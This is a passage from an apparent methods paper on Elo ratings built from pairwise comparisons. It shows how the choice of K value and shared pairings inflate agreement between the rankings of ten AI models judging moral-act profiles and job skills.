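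$$r = \frac{\sum_j a^j b^j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a^{2j}\,\sum_j b^{2j}}}, \qquad a = 1 - \frac{K_1}{695}, \quad b = 1 - \frac{K_2}{695}$$

with $j$ running from 0 to $m-1$. The table gives the results for the numbers of comparisons per item in the studies of moral acts and job skills.

| Comparisons per item | K = 16 and K = 32 | K = 8 and K = 32 | K = 8 and K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
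| 52 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |

With 15 comparisons per item, two rankings whose K values differ fourfold correlate at 0.99 even when both are pure chance. The agreement is highest in the smallest studies, where the ratings are least reliable, because after a few comparisons items rank roughly by number of wins whatever the K. It falls as comparisons accumulate because the larger K gives less weight to early results.

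Judges' ratings can also agree partly because the judges saw the same pairings. In the study of moral acts, the ten models' ratings of the 160 profiles had an average correlation of 0.94, but all ten judged the same 1,200 pairs in the same order. After 15 comparisons, Elo has only partly corrected for opponents' strength, so a profile that happened to meet weak opponents got a higher rating from every model. Drawing new pairs for each model would have prevented the models from sharing this bias.
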